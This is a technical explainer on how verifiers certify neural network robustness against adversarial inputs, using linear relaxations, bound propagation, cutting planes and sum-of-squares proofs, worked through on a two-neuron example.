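# How proof systems search for adversarial inputs when they certify neural network robustness

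## What a robustness proof has to rule out

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, computes a score for each class it can recognize, and outputs the class with the highest score. Researchers showed in the early 2010s that a change to the pixels too slight for a person to notice can change the output. An input designed to cause such an error is called an adversarial input. For example, a car's vision system may miss a stop sign that has been lightly vandalized (Albarghouthi, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, 2021).

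A network is robust at a given input if no adversarial input exists in a specified set around that input. Robustness verification tries to prove this. Testing is a poor substitute because it leaves almost all of that set untried. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 colour values. If an attacker may change each value by up to two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the set contains about 5^3072 images, a number with more than 2,100 digits. Random sampling hardly helps, because it can easily miss a rare failure that an attacker would search for deliberately. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

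### The verification problem

The specified set comes from the threat model, which Carlini and colleagues say covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. A proof that covers every allowed input holds whatever the attacker knows, so in verification the term can mean just the set S of inputs an attacker may choose. For images, S is usually every image in which no colour value differs from the original by more than a fixed amount ε. Carlini and colleagues concede that such sets are a highly limited picture of real attackers, but defend them on the grounds that they are well defined and that a network that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too.

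For each input x in S, let the violation v(x) be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class. A positive violation means that the network gives a wrong answer at x. (A tie counts as an attack here, to keep things simple.) The verification problem is then:

> maximize v(x) over all x in S.

If the maximum is below zero, the network is robust on S. If it is zero or more, the input that attains it is an attack. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) states verification as this search for the largest violation of a specification. Other work states the same problem with the sign flipped, minimizing the margin by which the right class wins.

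This maximization problem is hard because of the activation function. A ReLU returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, so each neuron is either on or off. A neuron is unstable if its input can be either positive or negative within the threat model. With n unstable neurons, there can be up to 2^n patterns of on and off. Within any single pattern the network is a linear function, which is easy to maximize over a simple set like S, so the difficulty comes from the number of patterns. The general problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

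### A network with two neurons

A very small network is enough to show what goes wrong. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and the attacker may set each of them anywhere between −1 and 1. Two hidden neurons compute

> a = ReLU(x1 + x2)
>
> b = ReLU(x1 − x2)

and the output is a + b. Suppose the attacker wins if the output reaches some threshold t, so that the violation is a + b − t.

The largest output is 2. If both neurons are on, the output is (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at most 2. If only one is on, the output is the sum or difference of two numbers between −1 and 1, so it is also at most 2. If both are off, the output is 0. Every input with x1 = 1, such as (1, 0), reaches 2. The network is therefore robust exactly when t is greater than 2.

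On a large network, this argument would require an astronomical number of cases. An attacker would typically use a gradient search, which computes the direction in which a small change to the input raises the violation fastest, steps that way, returns to the nearest point of S if it has left S, and repeats. At (0.5, 0), both neurons are on and the gradient points along x1, so a search starting there reaches (1, 0), where the output is 2. At (−0.5, 0), both neurons are off and the gradient is zero, so a search starting there never moves and finds only an output of 0. The output is flat like this over a quarter of the square.

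Either run gives a lower bound on the worst case, because the network does produce that output at that input. But the bound may be loose. With t = 1, a search that started at (−0.5, 0) would find no attack, even though attacks exist.

Something similar happens with serious networks. A defence can distort the gradients so that gradient attacks fail even though the adversarial inputs still exist, and Carlini and colleagues report that other researchers quickly found the evaluations behind most proposed defences to be wrong or incomplete. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing the attack on a copy of the defence that is as close as possible to the original but contains a planted adversarial input. If the attack misses that input, it is too weak to support a claim of robustness. The test is sensible, but passing it falls short of a guarantee about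 the original network.

### Searching a set that is too large

A relaxation gives an upper bound on the worst case. It replaces the exact set of attacks with a larger set that contains every real attack and is easier to search. The maximum over this larger set cannot be smaller than the maximum over the exact set.

The crudest relaxation bounds each neuron separately. In the example, x1 + x2 lies between −2 and 2, so a lies between 0 and 2, as does b. These intervals alone allow an output as large as 4. The search has found the combination a = 2 and b = 2, but no input produces it, because a = 2 requires x2 = 1 and b = 2 requires x2 = −1. A solution of the relaxed search that no real input produces is a spurious attack. This one arises because separate intervals don't record the relation between the two neurons. Albarghouthi gives an even starker example, a network that adds x to −x. Its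 output is always zero, but for x between 0 and 1 interval arithmetic returns the range from −1 to 1.

For thresholds above 4, the intervals prove the network robust. For thresholds of 2 or less, there is a real attack, and a decent gradient search will find it. In between, say at t = 3, the network is robust, but the intervals can't prove it. Someone who saw only the two bounds, 2 from the attack and 4 from the relaxation, could not tell whether they needed a better attack or a better proof.

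On real networks this undecided region can be very large. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) tested a network trained on the outputs of an attack, using CIFAR-10 images and allowing changes of up to 2/255 per colour value. Under AutoAttack, a widely used battery of attacks, the network still classified 73.26% of the test images correctly, but a verifier with up to 600 seconds per image could prove robustness for only 1.2%. A second network of the same design, trained partly on bounds from a relaxation, classified 70.71% correctly under attack and was provably robust on 64.4%.

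The comparison is rough because the certified figures cover only the first 500 test images. (On another dataset, the second network's certified figure is slightly higher than its score under attack, which would be impossible if both came from the same images.) But sampling error could not plausibly explain a 72-point gap. For most images, the first network was neither broken nor proved safe, and no one could have predicted from the networks' similar scores under attack how much harder it would be to verify.

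The gap can also be measured as a distance, which reverses the bounds. The smallest change with which an attack succeeds is then an upper bound on how far the network is safe, and the largest change for which a relaxation yields a proof is a lower bound. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) found that the upper bound was consistently 1.5 to 5 times the lower bound on networks for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10.

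### Sound, complete, certified

In logic, a proof method is sound if every statement it can prove is true, and complete if it can prove every true statement. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), applies both terms to neural networks. A sound verifier never calls a network robust when it is not, and a complete verifier, given enough time, finds either a proof of robustness or a real attack in every case.

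Bounding the neurons separately is sound but incomplete, as the case t = 3 shows. It is sound because the set of activations the bounds allow contains every activation that a real input can produce, so if the larger set holds no violation, neither does the smaller one. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a relaxation may add activations that no input can realize but must never leave out a true one. Treating a failed gradient attack as a proof of robustness would be unsound.

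Most proofs treat the network as computing with exact real numbers, but computers round. Albarghouthi warns that a network that is provably robust over the real numbers may not be robust when it runs on an actual machine.

People use incomplete methods because of a trade-off between scale and tightness. *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness by Li, Xie and Li (2020), describes a theorem behind this trade-off. Suppose a complete verifier can certify a network up to some distance. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, no polynomial-time method can guarantee certifying even a fixed fraction of that distance on every network. This result covers the worst case, so such methods may still do well on the networks people actually train.

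A robustness certificate is a finite object that proves no attack exists and that a simple program can check. Proving that an attack does exist is easy, because anyone can run the network on the adversarial input. If a proof bounds each neuron separately, the certificate is the list of intervals, which a checker can recompute in one pass through the network. Dvijotham and colleagues instead use a list of multipliers, numbers that penalize each departure from the network's equations. Every choice of multipliers yields a valid upper bound, and good choices yield a lower one. The bound therefore holds even if the optimizer that searched for the multipliers stops early or is faulty.

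### What the enlarged search finds

At t = 3 the interval method fails because it allows the spurious attack a = b = 2. In general, a proof system fails exactly when the enlarged set it searches contains a violation. One direction is obvious, since a proof cannot exclude a violation that the system's own rules allow. The converse, that a proof exists whenever the enlarged set contains no violation, is a theorem for each of the systems below, with some technical conditions for sum-of-squares. What a proof system can verify therefore depends on which impossible attacks it allows.

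Linear programming allows attacks whose activations are only approximately right, because a neuron's output may lie anywhere in the triangle relaxation, the smallest convex region containing the graph of its ReLU. Sum-of-squares allows averages that no real distribution of inputs produces. These averages come from a pseudo-expectation, which assigns values to low-degree polynomials and passes only limited tests for being an average over real points. First-order logic allows attacks made of nonstandard numbers, such as infinitesimals, that obey all the axioms, but allowing them never prevents a proof for ReLU networks.

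Each system also has its own natural search algorithm. *Automatability*, a set of lecture slides by de Rezende, pairs linear programming solvers with linear relaxations, semidefinite programming with sum-of-squares, and case splitting with a simple form of logical proof. According to the slides, a weak system is useful because, although it proves only simple facts, its proofs should be easier to find.

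A spurious attack can be used to refine the relaxation. Program verification has an established loop for this, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which *A Primal-Dual Perspective on Program Verification Algorithms (Extended Version)* (2025) describes as alternating between two searches. The first looks for a counterexample in the enlarged set. If the real system does not reproduce it, the second refines the set to exclude it, and the loop starts again. In the small network, the input (1, 1) gives 2 where the relaxation gave 4, so the refinement would add a constraint that links a to b.

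### Two ways to enlarge the attacks

"A larger set of attacks" can mean two things, with opposite consequences. A wider threat model adds real attacks. If the attacker in the example may choose inputs between −1.5 and 1.5, the true maximum rises from 2 to 3, and a network that was robust at t = 2.5 no longer is. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) widens the threat model for images with distortions that no small bound on pixel changes covers, such as artificial snow. Light snow placed by an optimizer causes more errors than heavy snow placed at random. A camera or an attacker could feed such images to the network.

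A relaxation adds spurious attacks, but it leaves the true maximum at 2 and changes only what one can prove about it. Proving robustness against a wider threat model gives a stronger result, whereas using a looser relaxation gives the same result if the proof succeeds, but the proof fails more often. A successful attack that adds snow to an image does not refute a certificate for small pixel changes. Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack from outside the stated threat model may be important research but does not break a defence whose claims do not cover it.

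### Five views

Researchers disagree about how to handle the gap between 2 and 4. Some use linear relaxations and accept loose bounds in exchange for speed, a tradeoff that *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) attributes to convex relaxations generally. Others favor sum-of-squares methods, which require more computation but keep track of how neurons vary together, information that is lost in the interval bounds. A third group keeps the search exact by splitting the problem into cases and using relaxations only to settle cases quickly, and accepts that running times can grow exponentially.

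The fourth view is that if ordinary training produces networks that are hard to verify, one should train them so that even a loose relaxation finds no adversarial input. De Palma's second network was trained this way, but it classifies only 81.55% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 88.23% for the network that nobody could verify. The last view is that worst-case proof is too strict a requirement, and that one should settle for a guarantee that holds with high probability, or for an estimate with no guarantee.

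## Linear programming: attacks with approximately correct activations

A verifier has to compute many bounds for each image. A CIFAR-10 image has nine wrong classes, so there are nine violations to bound. Before that, the verifier needs a lower and an upper bound on the input of every hidden neuron, because the relaxation depends on them. If it then splits the problem into cases, it repeats much of this work in each case. This is the main argument for linear relaxations that are fast to compute. When a method needs thousands of bounds, a loose bound that takes little more computation than running the network may be more useful than a tight one that takes an hour. Linear bounds also have very simple proofs.

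### The triangle relaxation

Suppose that a neuron's input z lies between l and u, where l is below 0 and u is above 0. On this range the graph of the ReLU consists of two line segments, one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and one from (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex region containing both is the triangle with those three corners. Its upper edge runs from (l, 0) to (u, u) and so has slope u/(u − l). The output a therefore satisfies

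> a ≥ 0
>
> a ≥ z
>
> a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

A neuron that is always on or always off needs no relaxation, because its output is already a linear function of its input. Replacing every unstable neuron with its triangle turns the whole search into a linear program, which maximizes a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Ehlers (2017) used this relaxation inside an exact solver, and Wong and Kolter (2018) based a standalone verifier on it in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*.

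The triangle is least accurate at z = 0. The real output there is 0, but the upper edge allows outputs up to −ul/(u − l), which is w/2 if the input ranges from −w to w. Looser input bounds therefore make the triangle taller, which loosens the input bounds of the next layer.

In the two-neuron network, both ReLU inputs range from −2 to 2, so

> a ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1
>
> b ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1.

Adding these gives a + b ≤ x1 + 2, which is at most 3. The interval bound was 4, and the true maximum is 2. The relaxed search reaches 3 at x1 = 1, x2 = 0 with a = b = 1.5, but the real network computes a = b = 1 there. Unlike the interval method's spurious attack, this one uses a single legitimate input, but both activations are 0.5 too high.

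The linear program proves the network robust for every threshold above 3. At t = 3 it fails, as the intervals did, because the largest relaxed violation is exactly zero and a tie counts as an attack.

### Farkas' lemma and multipliers

One way to prove something from linear inequalities is to multiply each of them by a nonnegative number and add the results. Farkas' lemma states that this method is always enough. Let g1, …, gm be linear functions of some unknowns, with constant terms allowed. Then exactly one of the following holds:

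If g1, …, gm are affine functions, then either some point satisfies g1 ≥ 0, …, gm ≥ 0, or some nonnegative multipliers λ1, …, λm make λ1·g1 + … + λm·gm equal to −1 everywhere, but not both.

They cannot both hold, because the sum could not be negative at a point satisfying all the inequalities. We can show that one of them must hold by eliminating the unknowns one at a time. Every inequality that contains the first unknown sets a lower or an upper limit on it. A suitable value exists exactly when no lower limit exceeds an upper limit, so we can replace these inequalities with all the comparisons between lower and upper limits. Each comparison is a sum of positive multiples of two of the old inequalities. After we eliminate all the unknowns, only inequalities between constants remain. If they are all true, a solution exists, and we can recover it by working backwards. If one is false, it has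 a negative number on the side that should be at least zero, and the multipliers used to derive it from the original inequalities, suitably rescaled, are the λ's.

Take t = 3.5 in the example. A relaxed attack would have to satisfy

> (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 − a ≥ 0
>
> (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 − b ≥ 0
>
> 1 − x1 ≥ 0
>
> a + b − 3.5 ≥ 0.

Adding all four gives −0.5 ≥ 0, so there is no such attack. (Multipliers of 2 would give the −1 in the lemma.)

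Linear programming duality extends this from yes-or-no questions to maximization. If one can write M − f as a sum of the constraints with nonnegative multipliers, then f is at most M wherever the constraints hold. The duality theorem adds that, when f has a finite maximum, the smallest M one can prove in this way equals that maximum. For the example the proof is the identity

> 3 − a − b = [(x1 + x2)/2 + 1 − a] + [(x1 − x2)/2 + 1 − b] + (1 − x1).

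The certificate is the list of multipliers, which are 1 for each of the three constraints on the right and 0 for all the others, such as a ≥ 0 and x2 ≤ 1. Given proofs of the input bounds l and u, a checker only has to confirm that no multiplier is negative and that the two sides are equal. The proofs of l and u can take the same form. For instance, x1 + x2 + 2 = (x1 + 1) + (x2 + 1) shows that the input of a is at least −2. In a deep network there is one such list for each bound on each unstable neuron.

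### Bounds from a backward pass

General-purpose solvers find the best multipliers, but Wong and Kolter judged it impractical to run one for every image and every wrong class. Since any valid multipliers give a valid bound, they wrote down good ones directly. Their method gives an upper bound on any weighted sum of the outputs. It starts with the weights in that sum and moves them back through the network, much as backpropagation does in training:

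- At a linear layer, multiply the weights by the transpose of the layer's matrix, and add the contribution of the layer's constant terms to the bound.
- At a neuron that is always on, keep the weight. At one that is always off, set it to zero.
- At an unstable neuron with positive weight, use the upper edge of the triangle: multiply the weight by u/(u − l), and add −l times the new weight to the bound.
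- At an unstable neuron with negative weight, use a lower bound a ≥ αz, which is valid for any α between 0 and 1: multiply the weight by α.

At the input, the remaining weights define a linear function. Its maximum over S is its value at the original image plus ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

In the example, a and b both start with weight 1. Each weight falls to 1/2 and adds 2 × 1/2 = 1 to the bound. At the input, x1 has weight 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and x2 has weight 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. The original input is (0, 0) and ε is 1, so the input adds another 1, for a total of 3. These three contributions match the three brackets in the identity above.

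Here one pass reaches the optimum of the linear program, but in general it may not, because the result depends on the values of α. Wong and Kolter proved that the best values give the optimum. In practice they fixed α at u/(u − l), which makes the whole pass linear in the weights.

The same calculation is called bound propagation when it is viewed as repeated substitution. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes it as eliminating neurons from last to first, replacing each with a linear upper or lower bound chosen by the sign of its weight. DeepPoly and CROWN, two widely used versions, set α to either 0 or 1, whichever gives the smaller relaxed region. Later versions adjust α by gradient steps.

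The input bounds l and u come from the same procedure. The box S gives the bounds for the first layer, a backward pass from the second layer gives the next ones, and so on. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, places interval arithmetic and bound propagation at opposite ends of a scale based on how many layers back each bound is propagated before intervals are used.

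Tracing bounds all the way back to the input can make them much tighter. Wong and Kolter tried a random network with two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 neurons and two outputs. For a small input set, the outputs ranged from 1.81 to 1.85 and from −1.33 to −1.29, and the linear relaxation matched these ranges closely. Interval bounds gave −11.68 to 13.47 and −16.36 to 11.48. On larger input sets, the linear relaxation also became much looser because more neurons were unstable.

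These bounds are also poor on normally trained networks. On a normally trained classifier of handwritten digits, with pixel changes of up to 0.1, Wong and Kolter could not certify any test image, although a gradient attack failed on about 18% of them. When they trained the network to keep the bound small, they proved that its error under any allowed attack was at most 5.82%, compared with 4.11% under the gradient attack. They also found that the quick bound was very close to the true optimum of the linear program on the network trained this way, but much further from it on random and normally trained networks. A failed proof may therefore reflect a poor choice of multipliers as well as a loose relaxation.

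The main advantage of these methods is their speed. Backward passes consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) do very quickly. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that these methods are two to three orders of magnitude faster than solving the verification problem directly with an off-the-shelf solver, especially on large networks.

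### Stronger inequalities for one neuron

No choice of α gives tighter bounds than the triangle relaxation, a limit that Salman and colleagues named the convex relaxation barrier in 2019. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues overcome this limit while still treating one neuron at a time. The triangle relates a neuron's output only to its total input z. They instead relate the output to the separate inputs making up z, each of which lies in a known interval, and derive the tightest convex relaxation for this case.

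For a = ReLU(x1 + x2), their formula gives two upper bounds:

> a ≤ 1 + x1
>
> a ≤ 1 + x2.

Both are easy to check. If the neuron is off, a is 0 and the right-hand sides are never negative. If it is on, a = x1 + x2, and neither input exceeds 1. The average of the two bounds is the upper edge of the triangle, so together they are stronger. For b the formula gives b ≤ 1 + x1 and b ≤ 1 − x2. Now

> 2 − a − b = [1 + x2 − a] + [1 − x2 − b],

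so the output is at most 2, which is exact. The spurious attack has disappeared: at x1 = 1, x2 = 0 the new inequalities allow a and b to be at most 1, their real values.

There can be too many inequalities to list. A neuron with d inputs may need ⌈d/2⌉ times the number of ways to choose ⌈d/2⌉ of those inputs, which is 2 for d = 2 but about 5 × 10^30 for d = 100. A verifier does not have to list them, because Tjandraatmadja and colleagues give a method that takes a relaxed solution and finds the most violated inequality in time proportional to d. The verifier can therefore solve the triangle relaxation, add the inequalities that exclude its spurious attack, and solve again. This is a form of the refinement loop that program verifiers use.

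They built two verifiers on this idea. OptC2V adds the inequalities to a linear program in three rounds. FastC2V runs a backward pass, then reconstructs the relaxed activations with a forward pass. It replaces the upper bound of any neuron whose activation violates a stronger one, and runs the backward pass again. In the example, starting from the spurious attack at (1, 0), FastC2V would replace both upper bounds and reach 2 in one repetition.

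The table shows how many images each method verified on four networks, with the average seconds per image in brackets. For each network, the methods were run on those of the first 1,000 test images that the network classified correctly. The allowed change to an image differs between networks, so the columns are not comparable. The last row counts the images on which a gradient attack failed, which is an upper limit on the number any sound verifier could verify.

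| Method | Digits, 6 layers of 100 | Digits, 9 layers of 200 | Digits, large convolutional | CIFAR-10, small convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 (0.7) | 259 (5.6) | 652 (7.4) | 359 (2.8) |
| FastC2V | 279 (8.7) | 392 (57.2) | 691 (16.3) | 390 (15.3) |
| Triangle linear program | 201 (50.5) | 307 (2,824.7) | 743 (24.9) | 373 (38.1) |
| OptC2V | 429 (136.7) | 528 (3,450.7) | 771 (102.0) | 398 (104.8) |
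| Attack failed | 842 | 911 | 831 | 482 |

On the network with nine layers of 200 neurons, solving the triangle relaxation to optimality took about 500 times as long as DeepPoly and verified 48 more images. FastC2V verified 133 more than DeepPoly in about a minute per image. This supports the cheap approach, in a qualified form: one well-chosen inequality in a fast pass was usually worth more than an exact solution of the weaker relaxation. (The large convolutional network was the exception.)

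On the smallest network, which had no special training, even OptC2V proved robustness for only about half of the images that survived the attack. On the large convolutional network, which was trained with bounds from a relaxation, it reached 93%.

De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, sped up the computation of bounds like OptC2V's by searching directly for multipliers on a GPU. One of their solvers keeps only a small set of the exponentially many multipliers and adds new ones where the relaxed solution violates an inequality. They report better bounds than off-the-shelf solvers in a tenth of the time. The stronger inequalities assume only an interval for each of the neuron's inputs, but a backward pass may have found tighter limits on the total z. They found that if a verifier drops those limits, the relaxation can end up looser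 than the triangle, so the verifier should keep both the limits and the stronger inequalities.

### Several neurons and general cutting planes

Another way past the barrier is to relax several neurons of a layer together. In the example, z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 each range from −2 to 2, but |z1| + |z2| never exceeds 2, so the possible pairs form a diamond inside the square given by the two ranges. Over the diamond, a + b is at most 2, so the smallest convex region containing the joint graph of both ReLUs has this bound among its constraints. Over the full square, the joint region would be no tighter than two separate triangles. The gain comes from knowing how the neurons' inputs are related, and working that out for many neurons takes a lot of computation.

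The verifier kPoly works with such groups. On the four networks in the table it verified 441, 506, 736 and 399 images, about as many as OptC2V. It reportedly took between 40 seconds and 8 minutes per image, though on different hardware. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, since theirs does not account for correlations between neurons in the same layer.

Zhang and colleagues go further and allow constraints that link neurons in any layers. They start from an exact formulation in which each unstable neuron has a switch s that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off:

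> a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·s, a ≤ z − l(1 − s).

With s = 1 these constraints force a = z, and with s = 0 they force a = 0. If s may be any number between 0 and 1, an attacker's best choice is s = (z − l)/(u − l), and substituting it gives back the upper edge of the triangle. A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that holds whenever every switch is 0 or 1 but excludes some fractional solutions. For the small network, a + b ≤ 2 is a cutting plane.

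General-purpose solvers for problems with such switches have long relied on cutting planes. Zhang and colleagues noticed that these solvers quickly solved some instances on which the best specialized verifiers ran out of time, sometimes without case splitting. Bound propagation previously could not use these cuts, because they may involve switches and distant layers. Zhang and colleagues' method, GCP-CROWN, gives each cut a nonnegative multiplier that changes the weights during the backward pass. A standard solver produces cuts on CPUs while bound propagation and case splitting run on GPUs. GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve every instance of the oval20 benchmark, averaging under five seconds each. Those runs also used case splitting, so the result is not due to cuts alone.

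Cuts also make certificates more complicated. A checker can add up the inequalities as before, but it also needs a proof that each cut holds for the real network. The proof for a ≤ 1 + x2 takes two lines, but a cut that a solver derives from many switches needs a longer one. An invalid cut would make the verifier unsound.

### What convex relaxations cannot express

Some of the looseness depends on how the network is built. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) asked which functions can be represented by at least one ReLU network on which a given relaxation is exact for every box of inputs. Among piecewise linear functions of one variable, interval bounds can be exact for all monotone functions but not for all convex ones. The triangle relaxation can also be exact for all convex functions, and relaxing a whole layer jointly can be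 exact for all piecewise linear functions of one variable.

With two inputs, the triangle relaxation fails even on the function max(x, y). If the network computes it as y + ReLU(x − y), the triangle gives an upper bound of 1.5 for inputs between 0 and 1, although the maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network for this function avoids the problem. Every such network has a point on the line x = y near which each neuron either never switches or switches exactly on that line. Near that point, the triangle relaxation of the whole network is no tighter than that of a single layer with one ReLU(x − y), which is inexact. The result is striking because the function rises in both inputs, so evaluating it at the top corner of the box gives its exact maximum.

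Stronger relaxations bound this function exactly. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows that relating ReLU(x − y) to both inputs separately is enough. This gives ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, which implies the bound of 1. The stronger inequalities for one neuron include the same constraint. A relaxation that groups only unstable neurons would not help, since this network has only one unstable neuron.

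But Mao and colleagues also proved that stronger convex relaxations have their own limit. In their example, the outputs p and q of two neurons can take any values in the triangle where p + q ≤ 1, or on either axis out to 2. The rest of the network computes |p − 1| + |q − 1|, which is at least 1 at all of these points. The neurons can produce both (2, 0) and (0, 2), so any convex region that contains all their possible outputs also contains the midpoint (1, 1), where the network's output is 0. A relaxation that treats each layer separately cannot remove the midpoint later, even if it is the best possible one for every layer. Scaling up the network's output makes the error arbitrarily large.

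Relaxing several layers together still fails on some deeper networks. If each constraint covers at most a fixed fraction of the layers, short of all of them, Mao and colleagues can insert layers that copy their input until the two halves of the example are too far apart for any one constraint to link them. They formalized all their proofs in Lean, a system for checking mathematics by computer.

Linear methods can still be useful despite these theorems, which concern exact bounds. A verifier needs only a bound on the right side of the threshold. The value 3 for the small network is wrong by half, but it is enough for any threshold above 3. Baader and colleagues also cite an earlier theorem that, for any continuous function on a closed, bounded set and any chosen error, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds accurate to within that error. Even the crudest relaxation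 can therefore work well on a suitable network, but the theorem does not guarantee that training will find that network or that it will be small enough to use.

The theorems rule out a complete verifier that relies only on one fixed convex relaxation. Mao and colleagues describe two ways around this limit. The first is to rewrite the network so that a layer-by-layer relaxation becomes exact, but their construction adds neurons that clip the output to its true range, so building it requires already knowing that range, which is the answer being sought. The second is to split the problem into cases and apply the relaxation to each.

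When a verifier splits the problem into cases, comparing the speed of relaxations also requires counting the cases each one needs. Mao and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, splitting with the best layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more cases than splitting with a relaxation of single neurons. In one constructed family of networks, it needs exponentially fewer cases and takes exponentially less time than DeepPoly. But the layer-by-layer relaxation takes a great deal of computation on large networks, and they leave practical algorithms to future work.

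## Sum-of-squares: attacks that are correct only on average

In the two-neuron network, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 cannot both be large, because their squares add up to 2·x1² + 2·x2², which is at most 4. A ReLU's output is never larger in size than its input, so the outputs a and b also satisfy a² + b² ≤ 4. Their sum is therefore at most 2√2, about 2.83, which is a tighter bound than the triangle relaxation's 3. The triangle relaxation cannot reproduce this argument because the argument considers both neurons together and uses products of variables, which the relaxation does not contain.

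Products matter far more in wide networks. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) analyses a network with n inputs between −1 and 1 and h hidden neurons. Each weight is randomly chosen to be −1 or 1, and the output is the sum of the activations. When every input is 0, the triangle lets each neuron output n/2, so the linear program's bound is at least hn/2. With high probability, the semidefinite program's bound is at most a constant times (h√n + n√h). If h equals n, the linear program's bound grows like n² and the semidefinite program's like n^1.5.

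The true maximum also grows like n^1.5. With random inputs, a typical neuron's total input has magnitude about √n, so the network's output is of order h√n. Giving each input the sign that most of its weights share yields an output of order n√h. The semidefinite bound is therefore correct up to a constant factor, while the linear bound becomes arbitrarily loose as the network grows.

Stronger inequalities for single neurons would not close this gap. A neuron outputs n when the inputs match its weights and 0 when they are exactly opposite. The average of those two inputs is zero and the average output is n/2, so any convex relaxation of that neuron alone must allow n/2 at the zero input. No real input brings all the neurons close to this output at once, but only a constraint that relates the neurons can rule it out. This is the best argument for using such constraints despite the extra computation.

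### The ReLU as a quadratic equation

Raghunathan and colleagues replace a = ReLU(z) with three conditions:

> a ≥ 0
>
> a ≥ z
>
> a(a − z) = 0.

The equation forces a to be either 0 or z, and the inequalities require a to be the larger of the two. This encoding is exact, so there are no spurious attacks at this stage. An input range l ≤ x ≤ u also becomes quadratic, as (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, which for the small network means x1² ≤ 1 and x2² ≤ 1. The verification problem is now to maximize a linear function subject to polynomial equations and inequalities. This is as hard as the original problem, but a different kind of proof applies to it.

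### Sum-of-squares certificates

A linear certificate multiplies each inequality by a nonnegative number. With polynomials, one can multiply an inequality by any polynomial that is never negative, and the simplest way to guarantee this is to write the polynomial as a sum of squares. An equation can be multiplied by any polynomial at all. Suppose the constraints are g1 ≥ 0, g2 ≥ 0 and so on, together with h1 = 0, h2 = 0 and so on. A sum-of-squares certificate that f is at most M is an identity

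> M − f = σ0 + σ1·g1 + σ2·g2 + … + τ1·h1 + τ2·h2 + …

in which every σ is a sum of squares and every τ is an arbitrary polynomial. At any point that satisfies the constraints, the right-hand side is at least zero, so f is at most M. The degree of the certificate is the highest degree of any term on the right.

A computer can search for such identities because a polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it equals vᵀQv, where v lists monomials and Q is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalue. Finding a suitable Q is a semidefinite program. The method misses polynomials that are never negative but are not sums of squares. The best-known example is Motzkin's polynomial, x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + 1 − 3x²y².

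The Positivstellensatz, a theorem of real algebraic geometry, guarantees that this loss is never final. It plays the part that Farkas' lemma plays for linear inequalities:

> A system of polynomial equations and inequalities has no real solution exactly when −1 can be written in the form of the right-hand side above, with products of the inequalities, such as g1·g2, also allowed.

Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification*, use the theorem to verify networks: they add the condition that the output exceeds some limit, and then look for a proof that the resulting system has no solution. *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (2024) builds the products into its definition of a sum-of-squares proof. A related theorem makes them unnecessary if the constraints themselves yield a sum-of-squares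 proof that all the variables are bounded. ReLU networks meet this condition, since

> z² − a² = (z − a)² + 2a(z − a),

and the last term is zero by the ReLU equation. A bound on the inputs therefore gives a bound on the first layer, and so on through the network. It follows that for every M above the true maximum, some certificate exists. The theorem does not say how high its degree must be.

### Pseudo-expectations

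When a linear program fails to prove a bound, it returns a point of the enlarged set that violates it. A failed sum-of-squares search returns a list of averages instead. A pseudo-expectation of degree d is a linear map E from polynomials of degree at most d to numbers, with

> E[1] = 1
>
> E[p²] ≥ 0 for every polynomial p of degree at most d/2.

The pseudo-expectation E satisfies the network's constraints if E[h·q] = 0 for every equation h = 0 and polynomial q, and E[g·p²] ≥ 0 for every inequality g ≥ 0 and polynomial p. Both conditions apply only to products of degree at most d.

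Every real input defines a pseudo-expectation in which E[p] is the value of p at that input and its activations. A probability distribution over real inputs also defines one. Some pseudo-expectations come from neither, and these are the spurious attacks of sum-of-squares. According to *Sum-of-squares proofs and the quest toward optimal algorithms* (2014), the two defining conditions capture surprisingly many of the properties of averages that people use in proofs. This helps explain why spurious attacks are often hard to exclude and why excluding them can give good bounds.

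If a degree-d certificate shows that f is at most M, applying the pseudo-expectation E to both sides of the identity gives E[f] ≤ M. Conversely, the 2014 survey proves that if a system of equations explicitly bounds its variables, then either a degree-d pseudo-expectation satisfies it or a degree-d certificate refutes it.

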